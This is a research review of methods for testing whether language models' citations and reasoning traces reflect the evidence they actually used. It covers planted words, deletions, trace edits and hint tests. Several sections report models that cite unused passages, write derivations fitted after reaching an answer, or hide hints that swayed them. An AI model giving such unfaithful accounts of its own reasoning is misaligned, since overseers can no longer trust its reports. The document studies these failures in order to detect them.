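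Khan and Bhuyan describe the main result as roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions. That fits NaturalQuestions and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven. They also give a pooled rate of 10.7% for all four datasets, although their counts add up to 170 of 1,987, or 8.6%. They can't tell whether the low rate on RAGTruth comes from its web text or its longer answers. Either way, a rate from one dataset is weak evidence of how the same model will behave on another.

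### Search agents trained for correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same base model. *Search-R1* (2025) describes an agent trained with a simple outcome-based reward. The agent in *ReSearch* (2025) was rewarded for word overlap between its final answer and the reference answer, and for correct formatting. In *R-Search*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a reward for evidence. Their agent copies out the relevant text it has found, and a different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, tries to answer the question from that text. The reward is larger when that model's answer is closer to the reference answer.

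The R-Search reward therefore covers more than the answer, though Khan and Bhuyan use the term "answer-only" in summarizing their findings. But the evidence reward applies to the copied text as a whole, and none of the three rewards depends on which passage the agent cites for a particular sentence.

The training did improve answers. Over seven question sets, R-Search averaged 53.6% on two measures of agreement with the reference answers, compared with 37.8% for the base model with a single search. To see whether citations had improved as well, Khan and Bhuyan subtracted the base model's attributable rate from each agent's:

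DiD = Attr(agent) − Attr(base model)

DiD stands for difference-in-differences, since each attributable rate is already a difference between planted and control runs. A negative value means that the agent's citations followed planted words less often than the base model's did. The table gives the values for the main variant in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Dataset | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
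|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | −1.2 (−6.9 to 4.2) | +0.1 (−3.9 to 4.2) | +0.7 (−4.6 to 5.0) |
| QAMPARI | +4.3 (−0.5 to 9.7) | −1.6 (−5.1 to 2.3) | +3.1 (−1.4 to 7.3) |
| HAGRID | −0.9 (−4.9 to 3.2) | −1.2 (−4.9 to 2.5) | +3.8 (−0.3 to 8.0) |
| RAGTruth | +1.3 (−0.5 to 3.0) | +0.8 (−0.7 to 2.2) | +3.0 (1.2 to 4.8) |

Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ significantly from the base model on any dataset. Khan and Bhuyan estimate that their samples gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven points. The base rate is 14%, so training would have had to halve it before the study was likely to detect a change. The interval for Search-R1 on NaturalQuestions includes a fall of that size. The intervals for ReSearch are narrower and rule out improvements of much more than five points. The study is good evidence against a large improvement, but it could have missed a modest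 one.

R-Search's rate was higher than the base model's on all four datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on RAGTruth, where the rate was 5.9% for R-Search and 2.9% for the base model. Two robustness checks gave weaker evidence. R-Search's rate was higher on three of the four datasets, with no significant differences, both when the words were planted in foreign passages and when Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation anywhere in the answer. R-Search's training may have made it more sensitive to matching words, since the training instructions tell the agent to copy evidence in its original wording. The study can't test this explanation, and without a comparison model that received ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, it can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of further training in general.

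Another limit of the design is that the agents had to answer in one turn from passages they hadn't chosen, although they had learned to search over several rounds and to write in their own tagged format. Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' own searches and gave every model the same five passages, so a difference in citations can't come from one agent having found better sources. But an agent that would normally have searched again may have replied "I don't know" instead. Search-R1 gave that reply to 42% of the NaturalQuestions items and 52% of the QAMPARI items, compared with 30% and 37% for the base model. R-Search gave it least often on every dataset.

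Khan and Bhuyan also discarded every answer that broke the citation format, which removed more of Search-R1's answers than of the base model's, so the rates come from partly different sets of claims. If R-Search answered questions that the base model declined because the passages were poor, its citations may have been easier to move for that reason alone. Only a test with live searching would show whether training also changed how the agents cite sources they find themselves.

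The planting test also does not cover the agents' reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* found that the reasoning traces of Search-R1 and ReSearch did not always match their searches, the search results or their final answers. These mismatches are separate from citation errors, since an agent can describe its search accurately and still cite the wrong passage.

### Why the two studies' rates differ

On NaturalQuestions, Command R+ cited a relevant but previously uncited passage in 57% of cases, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so in 14%. The control doesn't explain this gap, because by Khan and Bhuyan's reasoning the control rate would also be zero in Wallat and colleagues' experiment if Command R+ always gives the same answer to the same input.

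The citation format probably matters a lot. Command R+ can cite several passages for one phrase, so it can add the altered passage to its original citations, as it did with Carl Weathers. Qwen had to end each sentence with exactly one citation, so the altered passage had to replace the original. Getting a model to add a citation is much easier than getting it to replace one, and the result is less serious for a reader because the supporting passage is still cited.

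The denominators also differ. Wallat and colleagues excluded cases in which the phrase did not recur, and their rate could be as low as 39% if those cases were included. Khan and Bhuyan object to the exclusion because the words recurred in 60% to 74% of answers even when nothing had been planted, so recurrence does not show that planting had any effect. That is true, but Wallat and colleagues used recurrence only to find the same claim in the new answer. Khan and Bhuyan did this using word overlap between sentences.

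The two studies also planted different material. Wallat and colleagues planted phrases that Command R+ had marked with a citation, which were often names that answered the question. Khan and Bhuyan's rule selects long words, whether or not they include the answer. They could plant these in any uncited passage, while Wallat and colleagues used only passages that Command R+ had predicted to be relevant. The models and search methods differed as well, so we can't conclude from the two rates that Command R+ cites less faithfully than Qwen. That would require giving both models the same test with the same citation rules.

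### Matching words or following instructions

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another explanation for their results. The prompt tells the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage contains words from the claim, so a model that cites it may simply be following the prompt. The Heath Ledger case makes this plausible. The cartoon summary already mentions Batman and the Joker, and it now ends with "Heath Ledger plays the". The fragment doesn't name the film, but a reader could easily complete it as "the Joker". The model may have taken its answer from that line in the second run, in which case the new citation does point to text it used.

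The foreign passages are harder to explain in this way. A speech by Nixon that ends with "Carl Weathers" gives no information about *Rocky*, yet Command R+ cited random passages of this kind in 12% of cases, and Qwen cited them in 2% to 11%. The subject of the passage clearly matters too, so word matching is not the only influence. Qwen cited foreign passages about half to three quarters as often as passages retrieved for the question. The gap was much larger for Command R+, though its random passages were added to the original five rather than replacing any of them. Both readings probably apply to some of the cases, but the rates for foreign passages are the safer estimate of how often a model cites a passage for its words alone.

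Even those cases do not show that the claim came from memory. A model could read the answer in the Ledger article and then choose its citation by matching words. The answer would depend on the evidence, and only the citation would be wrong. Abbas and colleagues draw a similar distinction between the planting test and their own, which replaces a fact in the passages. They argue that planting detects citations attached without support, while their test detects answers produced without the passages.

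Van Dort and Heuss also changed how often a model cites with almost no effect on whether its answers were correct. They took the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promote citing and amplified them by 20%, which restored more than 90% of missing citations. The inputs contained only one passage, so the result concerns whether a model cites at all, not which of several passages it chooses.

Several further tests could help decide between the readings. Khan and Bhuyan suggest checking a sample of the moved citations by hand, but have not done so. If people judged that the altered passage now supported the claim, the model's choice would be defensible. Experimenters could also plant the same words in scrambled order. A model that matches words should still move its citation, while one that reads the passage for information should do so much less often. Another test could vary where the words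 appear, since Khan and Bhuyan always put them at the end of the passage, where they may attract more attention. The most direct test would trace, inside the model, whether the answer in the second run drew on the original passage, the altered one or memory. Wallat and colleagues also call for work on models' internal states, because their test assumes that adding an irrelevant passage does not change how the model reaches its answer.

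Which reading is correct also matters for training. Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the test to reinforcement learning. The procedure would plant words from the model's own answer in an uncited passage, generate the answer again, and lower the reward if the model moves its citation to that passage. The penalty would not need a model judge, and it would apply directly to citations. But if many of the moved citations are reasonable responses to what the passage now contains, the penalty would teach the model to disregard relevant text. A model could also avoid the penalty by learning to keep its first citation even when another passage offers better support.

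## Deleting the cited evidence

A deletion test removes the cited text and records whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model may still have used the cited text originally, then reached the same answer from another source, such as a second passage or its memory, once that text was gone. This is the main reason deletion results mislead.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Deletion can answer two questions. Is the cited evidence enough to produce the answer (sufficiency)? And does the model need that evidence to produce it (necessity, or comprehensiveness)? The usual formulas come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for classifiers that highlight the parts of a text behind their predictions. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its original answer to the full input x, and let r be the evidence:

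comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means the answer became much less likely without the evidence. A low sufficiency score is better, because it means the evidence alone makes the answer about as likely as the full input does. SelfCite, a method for training models to cite, uses both kinds of score as rewards.

Suppose a model reads five passages, answers that the German parliament voted in 1991 to move to Berlin, and cites passage B. Suppose also that it gives "1991" a probability of 0.90 with all five passages, 0.35 without B, and 0.85 with B alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so B is enough for the answer and the other passages don't replace it. If B described the vote but another passage gave the year of that parliamentary session, the probability with B alone might be only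 0.40. Sufficiency would then be 0.50, and B would be needed but not enough.

Necessity is more useful than sufficiency for detecting post-rationalization. A model that answers from memory and then cites a passage that agrees will probably give the same answer when it sees only that passage, so the citation looks sufficient.

As a baseline, DeYoung and colleagues also measured how far confidence falls when randomly chosen words are deleted. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.058 for random words, 0.129 for the words with the highest attention weights and 0.187 for words chosen by LIME, which perturbs the input and fits a simple model to the results. These scores are averages over deletions ranging from 1% to 50% of the text. The attention weights agreed best with the words that human annotators had marked as evidence, even though deleting the words chosen by LIME reduced confidence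 more.

### Comparing with other deletions

*DocTrace* (Xiang, Guan et al., 2026) applied a necessity test to a system that answers questions about long PDFs. The system selects relevant pages, splits them into blocks such as paragraphs and tables, and writes a graph that links the cited blocks to intermediate conclusions and an answer. When the researchers masked the cited blocks and asked the same model again, the answer changed in 264 of 319 cases (82.8%). When they masked the same number of uncited blocks, it changed in 30 of 313 (9.6%).

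Masking leaves gaps in the input, and some answers change after any disturbance, so the 80% figure for cited blocks would be hard to interpret without the 7% figure for uncited ones. If both figures had been 80%, the experiment would have shown only that the model was unstable. The 73-point difference is the part of the effect that depends on which blocks the researchers masked. They masked equal numbers of cited and uncited blocks but don't report matching them by length or topic. Removing a page heading is less likely to change an answer than removing a table on the question's subject, so masking relevant but uncited blocks would be a stricter control.

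Xiang and colleagues tested only answers that were originally correct, so the result does not cover citations attached to wrong answers. They also note that the result does not show that the model follows its own graph internally. A model could read the answer in a table and then construct a graph that cites the table, and masking the table would still change the answer.

*CUE-R* uses three kinds of edit. Its experiments gave a model five passages for each HotpotQA question and picked one target, preferably a passage that the model reported using and that the dataset lists as supporting. They then removed the target, replaced it with a related passage that did not support the answer, or added a second copy of it. Three scores track the effects separately:

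- Correctness is the share of answers that match the reference, allowing for small differences in wording.
- Grounding is the share of the passages the model reports using that the dataset lists as supporting.
- Confidence error is the gap between the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The results cover 200 questions for Qwen-3 8B and 100 for GPT-5.2:

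| Model | Target passage | Correctness | Grounding | Confidence error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | Unchanged | 58.5% | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Qwen-3 8B | Removed | 28.5% | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Qwen-3 8B | Replaced | 27.0% | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-3 8B | Duplicated | 58.5% | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | Unchanged | 69.0% | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.2 | Removed | 48.0% | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | Replaced | 49.0% | 0.53 | 0.42 |
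| GPT-5.2 | Duplicated | 67.0% | 0.88 | 0.34 |

Separate scores can reveal effects that a correctness score alone would not show. On one question comparing two musical acts, Qwen-3 8B still gave the right answer after the target was duplicated, but its stated confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.5. The decline in grounding after removal is less informative than it looks, because a model that lists no passages, as it might when it answers "Unknown", automatically gets a grounding score of zero.

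### Averaging the two scores

*Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2026) averages sufficiency and necessity into one faithfulness score, and uses it to decide when a model should switch from reasoning in prose to using a grid. The model reads a short story about the positions of objects, answers a question and names the sentences that support its answer. Sufficiency is 1 if the model gives the same answer from those sentences alone, and 0 otherwise. Necessity is 1 if the model replies "don't know" when those sentences are removed, and 0 otherwise.

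The average of sufficiency and necessity doesn't show which test an answer failed. A score of 0.5 could mean that the cited sentences were sufficient but not necessary, or the reverse. The two scores were also almost uncorrelated for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.06 on both sets of stories. On StepGame, whose stories require chains of up to ten steps, the correlation with whether the answer was correct was 0.35 to 0.59 for sufficiency, depending on the model, and at most 0.05 for necessity.

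The strict rule for necessity may explain part of this. If the model answers "left" with the sentences and "above" without them, its answer depended on them, but necessity is 0 because the model didn't decline to answer. *DocTrace* would count the same case as a change. The rule therefore measures a model's tendency to decline when it lacks evidence, as well as its use of evidence.

On SpaRTUN, a second set of stories, necessity had a negative correlation with correctness (−0.07 to −0.11), meaning that answers which passed the necessity test were correct slightly less often. Rajpal and colleagues call this desirable because an answer that stays the same when its evidence is deleted is less likely to be reliable, but that would make the correlation positive.

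### Many random deletions

An answer may cite several passages or none, and a reader may want to know which of a hundred sentences influenced it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimated this with random deletions. They distinguish contributive attribution, which finds the text that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds text that supports it. Their method has four steps:

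1. Split the context into d sentences and delete a random subset, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
2. Compute the probability p that the model would write the original statement from what remains.
3. Repeat this with other random subsets.
4. Fit a linear model to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it was missing, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's influence score. A weight of 3 means that including the sentence multiplies the odds of the statement by about 20. LASSO, the fitting method, sets most weights to zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it keeps the number of runs low. In one example with a 98-sentence context, 32 runs with random deletions were enough, whereas deleting one sentence at a time would take 98 runs.

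Cohen-Wang and colleagues judged the scores by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how much less likely the statement became. By this measure, their method matched or beat attention weights, gradients and text similarity on three datasets. This tests whether the scores predict the effects of deletion, which the method is fitted to do. A more independent check used contexts containing a planted malicious instruction. When it changed the response, the method ranked the instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

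### A second copy of the fact

If another passage states the same fact, deleting the cited passage may not change the answer. This result shows that the cited passage was unnecessary, but not that the model ignored the documents or that its citation was unfaithful.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often the information needed to answer a question also appears outside the listed evidence in long documents with charts and tables. One question asks for the largest percentage of voters in a report who thought that a campaign involved more mudslinging than earlier ones. The dataset lists a chart on page 7 as the evidence, but the percentage also appears in the text of page 7 and twice on page 34. In a sample from MMLongBench-Doc, the benchmark that Xiang and colleagues used, 19.5% of the applicable questions had such a copy. Human reviewers found copies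 that the original annotation had missed, so the true share is probably higher.

The researchers then took questions that had copies and that the models had answered correctly. They masked either the listed evidence or every known copy as well. For comparison, they masked facts whose key words or figures appeared in only one place. The table gives the share of correct answers that survived:

| Model | Questions with copies | Listed evidence masked | All known copies masked | Single-location facts masked |
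|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

The samples are small, but the gap between the two kinds of masking is at least 40 points for every model. Copies may therefore account for some of the 17% of DocTrace answers that remained after masking, though the system reads only the pages it selects, so copies on other pages would not affect its answers.

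*CUE-R* found a similar pattern in 13.7% of 51 HotpotQA questions with two supporting passages. Removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both made the answer fail. *CUE-R* describes these passages as complementary, but they look more like substitutes, since the model could manage with either one.

Random deletion handles repeated evidence better than deleting one passage at a time, but it splits the credit between the copies. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and having at least one of them raises the log odds of the answer by 4. Deleting either sentence alone has no effect, so each scores 0. If random deletion removes each sentence in half of the runs, each gets a weight of about 2, because a sentence affects the answer only when its copy is missing. That is half the weight it would get if the other sentence weren't there.

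Masking every copy of a fact shows whether the answer depends on it. Yuan and colleagues point out that it doesn't show which copy the model used. If a model takes a number from page 34 but cites a chart on page 7 that contains the same number, no combination of deletions will reveal the mismatch.

### Answers the model already knows

A model may take "1991" from passage B and cite it faithfully, but still answer "1991" after B is deleted because it has also memorized the date. The test then wrongly suggests that the citation was post-rationalized. The same thing can happen if another passage contains the date. Deleting every passage that contains it helps to separate these two explanations, because the answer should then disappear unless the model has memorized it.

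In *CUE-R*, Qwen-3 8B got 22% of the questions right when it had no passages and answered from its own knowledge, and 28.5% right when only the target was missing. The two figures come from separate runs with different instructions, but they suggest that memory could explain many of the answers that stayed correct after the target was removed.

Abbas and colleagues measured how well deletion can tell apart claims taken from memory and claims taken from the passages. They used labels from their own test, which replaces a fact in the passages, and scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random claim of one kind above a random claim of the other. Chance is 0.5. Deleting one passage at a time scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models. No model had more than 70 claims from memory, so these estimates are imprecise. The labels are also imperfect, since three annotators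 agreed with them in 77% to 82% of cases on answers from Qwen2.5-14B.

The best approach compared the model's predictions with and without any passages, looking only at the exact word or number in dispute, and averaged 0.79. Abbas and colleagues conclude that even this measures what was in the model's memory rather than what the model used. A model can take a fact from a passage even when that fact is also in its memory. To create their labels, they edited passages to support a different answer, which avoids this problem because memory and the passage then lead to different outputs.

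*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tries to identify memory from deletion scores directly. It starts from the drop in log probability when passage i is missing:

sᵢ = log p(answer | all passages) − log p(answer | all passages except i)

The method sets negative scores to zero and divides each score by the total. If a passage's share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages, the method treats it as support from the context. Otherwise, it treats the passage as covered mainly by the model's own knowledge. The shares don't reflect the size of the total. If one of five passages scores 0.01 and the others score zero, that passage has a share of 1 and counts as support, although deleting it barely changed the answer. A passage can also have a low share because it is irrelevant or because another passage repeats it, even if the model doesn't already know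 what it says.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Copies and memory make evidence look less necessary than it was, but an unnatural input can make it look more necessary. If deletion leaves a broken paragraph or a context unlike the model's training data, the answer may change because the model handles such text badly, even if the deleted evidence had no influence on the original answer. Sufficient evidence can also look insufficient when tested alone, because a few isolated sentences are an unusual input too.

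Random deletion is especially likely to produce inputs unfamiliar to the model, since ContextCite removes about half of the sentences in each run. Retraining the model on inputs with the same amount of text missing makes them familiar, but the results then describe a new model instead of the one that gave the original answer. DeYoung and colleagues mention a method that retrains the model this way, but they reuse the existing model in their own tests.

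Replacing the evidence is an easier way to test whether a shorter context explains the loss in correctness. In *CUE-R*, Qwen-3 8B lost 31.5 points of correctness when a passage was replaced, which kept the number of passages at five, and 30 points when the passage was removed. The shorter context therefore probably explains little of the loss from removal. Adding a second copy of the passage also lengthened the input but left correctness the same. The comparison is imperfect because a replacement can mislead the model as well as deprive it of evidence. *CUE-R* treats its results as sensitivity to changes in the prompt, because each edit alters the input's length, its content and the model's attention at once.

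## Editing the written reasoning

A model could write a reasoning trace and then ignore it, which deleting a passage of evidence would not reveal. To test whether the answer depends on the trace, researchers keep the question the same and edit the trace. They cut it short, insert an error or substitute a trace written from different evidence, and check whether the answer changes.

### The first trace edits

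In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested four edits to the reasoning trace of a 175-billion-parameter model, using multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. They truncated the trace after each sentence in turn, replaced one sentence with a mistaken version, paraphrased the trace, or replaced all of it with dots.

Truncating the trace and inserting mistakes test whether the model uses the content of the trace. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The other two edits test whether a trace helps for reasons other than its content. Replacing the trace with dots gives the model the same extra computation, but it did not raise accuracy. Paraphrasing the trace would remove any information hidden in its exact wording,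 and accuracy stayed about the same.

The model's reliance on the trace did not match how much the trace improved its accuracy. On one set of logic questions, the trace raised accuracy by only one point, yet the model relied on it more than on six of the other seven sets. Lanham and colleagues had no independent record of how the model actually reasoned, so they could not say how much weight to give each test. Their traces also averaged only four sentences, while current reasoning models often write thousands of words.

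### Planting flawed reasoning

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, built a benchmark around planted errors. A model first answers a question normally, producing a trace r and an answer a. The experimenters then insert a flawed argument r′ at the start of the model's thinking and let it continue, which produces a new trace r_new and a new answer a′. Let S(t) be the stance of a text t, meaning the answer it supports. The model's reasoning is faithful on that question if it meets two conditions:

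- Stance consistency: in both runs, each part of the output supports the same answer as what came before it, or explicitly identifies what was wrong there.
- Causal influence: S(r_new) ≠ S(r) or S(a′) ≠ S(a). The planted argument changed the stance of the reasoning, the answer or both.

They count only cases in which r′ and the original trace support different answers, because otherwise an unchanged answer would be uninformative.

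Suppose a model correctly works out that 12 boxes of 8 pens contain 96 pens, and the planted argument concludes that there are 86. These are four possible outcomes in the second run, scored by the formula:

| What the model does next | Answer | Consistent | Influenced | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 86 | 86 | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Accepts 86 in the trace, then answers 96 without explanation | 96 | No | Yes | Unfaithful |
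| Works out 96 without mentioning the error | 96 | No | No | Unfaithful |
| Points out the error and works out 96 | 96 | Yes | No | Unfaithful |

The last row shows a weakness in the definition. A model that openly rejects a bad argument and returns to its original answer gives an honest account, but it fails the second condition. A high score therefore partly reflects a tendency to follow planted errors.

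OpenAI's o3 wrote the flawed arguments, GPT-5 screened them, and 7,186 of 8,499 passed. They cover seven tasks: code, mathematics, logic, tables, biomedical abstracts, legal decisions and paper reviews. Across 12 open-weight models, 49.7% of the cases were unfaithful. The share of faithful cases ranged by model from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B, and by task from 24.2% on code to 70.2% on legal decisions. Inconsistency after the insertion was the most common failure. Han and colleagues suggest that code and mathematics score low because models have to fix an error there before they can finish, and often do so silently.

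Accuracy predicted these scores poorly. Han and colleagues compared average accuracy with average faithfulness for each combination of model and task, after removing overall differences between models and between tasks. The weighted correlation was 0.090, with a 95% interval from −0.141 to 0.312. This interval rules out a strong relation but not a weak positive one. Because the comparison uses averages, it does not show whether individual correct answers are more likely to be faithful than wrong ones.

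They also found that adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the faithful share from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Reinforcement learning may have made the traces less faithful, but a model that had become better at resisting planted errors would also score lower.

In the task on biomedical abstracts, a model can be faithful in this sense without being faithful to the evidence. The planted argument may rest on a misreading of the abstract. A model that accepts the misreading and answers accordingly counts as faithful, even though its answer now contradicts the document.

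### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

A model's answer can also stay correct when its reasoning no longer supports it. As a model writes, it caches intermediate results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. Long traces make this cache large, and many compression methods save memory by discarding the entries for tokens that seem unimportant. Developers usually judge these methods by answer accuracy.

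Ai, He and Guo (2026), in *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, checked the reasoning as well. An uncompressed model wrote a trace for each question. Each method then received the same trace, compressed the part of the cache that held it, and wrote the rest of the output. A model judge graded the answer and the reasoning separately, and agreed with a human on 94.6% of 400 outputs. In another test, the researchers inserted a wrong answer into the trace and recorded how often the final answer stayed the same. These are some of the results for Qwen3-8B on three years of AIME problems:

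| Cache | Correct answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning | Answer unchanged by inserted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 67.4% | 4.3% | 92.8% |
| KIVI (keeps every token at lower precision) | 67.4% | 4.5% | 90.7% |
| SnapKV (discards tokens) | 50.0% | 65.5% | 61.6% |
| StreamingLLM (discards tokens) | 20.0% | 23.5% | 22.8% |

The third column covers only correct answers. With SnapKV, about two thirds of these had faulty reasoning, though an accuracy score would credit them all. The loss of harder problems can't explain this. Among problems that both the compressed and uncompressed models got right, and for which the uncompressed model's reasoning was sound, the reasoning was faulty 64.8% of the time with SnapKV and 4.2% with KIVI. In 94% of the faulty SnapKV cases, the model reached the answer first and then wrote a derivation to fit it.

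The result depends on a harsh setting, in which the discarding methods kept only 256 tokens of the trace. It also depends on an artificial procedure, in which the uncompressed model had already solved the problem and its conclusion could be copied. When Ai and colleagues let the compressed models write their own traces for the 2026 problems, SnapKV answered only eight of 30 correctly (26.7%), but none of those eight answers had faulty reasoning. Eight answers is a small sample, but it suggests that the large gap arises mainly when a finished trace is available.

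Results differed for questions about long documents. On RULER, which hides the relevant facts among distracting text, the methods that discard tokens reduced accuracy from 78.9% to between 27.7% and 61.2%. These questions require exact facts, whereas a model can often recover the answer to a mathematics problem from a conclusion or a partial cue.

Li and colleagues found the same reliance on conclusions without compressing anything. When they gave Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B only the final line of a trace, accuracy stayed within two points of the full-trace result. Removing only that line lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points. Relying mostly on a trace's conclusion is convenient when the conclusion is right, but it can be harmful if the evidence changes afterwards.

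### When the trace and the evidence disagree

Li and colleagues created conflicts by having a model answer a question using passages from one version of the evidence and a reasoning trace written for the other. They made the edited version by replacing the answer wherever it occurred in the question's supporting passages, for example by giving the comedian Jimmy Fallon a different birthplace. They kept only the pairs of versions from which a second model could recover both intended answers. This left 683 pairs from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining passages. They then kept a pair only if the tested model's trace for each version gave the answer that version's passages supported, which left 533 HotpotQA pairs for gpt-oss-20b.

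Crossing the two versions gives four combinations:

| | Trace from original passages | Trace from edited passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages at answer time | Agree | Conflict |
| Edited passages at answer time | Conflict | Agree |

The model answered in one of two ways. In continuation, the researchers put the current passages first, followed by the stored trace inside the model's own thinking block. They then closed the block, and the model wrote a short answer. In a separate answer call, they turned thinking off and put the trace before the passages.

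These runs produced two measurements. The trace's contribution is accuracy with the trace minus accuracy without it, in cases where the trace and passages agree. Evidence-following is the share of cases where they conflict in which the model gives the answer in the current passages.

| Model and dataset | Contribution, continuation | Contribution, separate call | Evidence-following, continuation | Evidence-following, separate call |
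|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 4.7 points | 4.7 points | 24.0% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 5.2 | 8.3 | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 14.4 | 19.0 | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 6.6 | 3.7 | 14.1% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 14.1 | 9.6 | 10.7% | 40.7% |

The contributions differ by at most 4.7 points between the two ways of answering, while evidence-following differs by 30 to 61 points. Relying on a trace is therefore different from deferring to it. Under continuation, gpt-oss-20b answered 96.7% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with a trace that agreed with the passages, and 92.0% with no trace. The passages alone were nearly always enough, so removing the trace could lower accuracy only slightly. Since both sources supported the same answer, a correct answer didn't show which one the model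 had followed. In the conflicts, where the sources supported different answers, the same model gave the trace's answer 69.4% of the time.

A model can therefore pass a test of whether it uses its reasoning and still ignore its evidence. Its trace is necessary, as Jia and colleagues define the term, but the trace relies on passages that have been removed, and the model does not correct for their absence.

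Memory explains part of the result. Under continuation, gpt-oss-20b followed the trace in 77.1% of conflicts when the trace gave the original answer, which the model might also have remembered. It still followed the trace in 61.7% of conflicts when the trace gave the invented answer, which the passages and possibly the model's memory contradicted.

The two ways of answering differ in where the trace sits, which input comes last and how the instruction is worded. Li and colleagues changed only the order by putting the passages before the trace in the separate call. On HotpotQA, this lowered evidence-following by 36.4 points for Gemma4-E4B and 31.3 for Qwen3-14B, which is most of the gap. For gpt-oss-20b, it accounted for only 7.2 points of a 54-point gap, so placing the trace in the thinking block or the wording of the instruction mattered more there. Telling a model that the trace was its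 own earlier reasoning raised evidence-following by 3 to 8 points, so it did not make the model defer more to the trace.

Telling the model to check its trace didn't help either. When Qwen3-14B was told to compare the trace with the passages and follow the passages if they disagreed, it followed them in only 12.9% of HotpotQA conflicts, compared with 14.1% without the instruction. The average length of its output barely changed, so it apparently answered without writing out any check. When it reasoned afresh, with the old trace supplied as notes that might be wrong, it followed the passages in 86.6% of conflicts, but this roughly doubled the amount of text it generated.

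In continuation, the model sees what appears to be its own finished reasoning about the passages, with no sign that anyone has changed them. Repeating the conclusion is a reasonable response to that input, so the 24.0% is weak evidence about how gpt-oss-20b would act if it knew its sources had been updated. It's better evidence about systems that store a trace and insert new documents around it. Adding distracting passages lowered gpt-oss-20b's evidence-following on MuSiQue from 62.1% to 41.3%, even with a separate call.

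The study also shows that deleting documents after a model has written its trace can greatly understate how much the answer depends on them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model, changed 23.9% of its answers when Li and colleagues removed its trace, but only 6.9% when they kept the trace and removed all the passages. By then, the trace already contained information from the passages. For six smaller models, they also withheld the supporting passages from the start, leaving only distracting ones. Accuracy on HotpotQA was then at most 15.0%, compared with 48.0% to 61.8% with all the passages.

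### Whether a trace admits a hint

These tests all change the trace, but another common test changes the prompt and checks whether the trace mentions the change. An experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

Chen, Benton and colleagues used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that changed its answer, and that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%.

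Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. In 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted option, the share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the classifier was different, and the model version may have been too, so an acknowledgement rate is specific to the hints and classifier used as well as to the model.

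Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. They acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases but a claim about their own earlier answer in only 35.5%. Part of that difference may be noise, because some answers change between runs for unrelated reasons and match the hinted option by chance. In those cases, there is no influence from the hint to acknowledge. Only 650 answers switched to the hinted option after the claim about an earlier answer, the fewest for any of the five text hints, so chance switches could make up a larger share of them.

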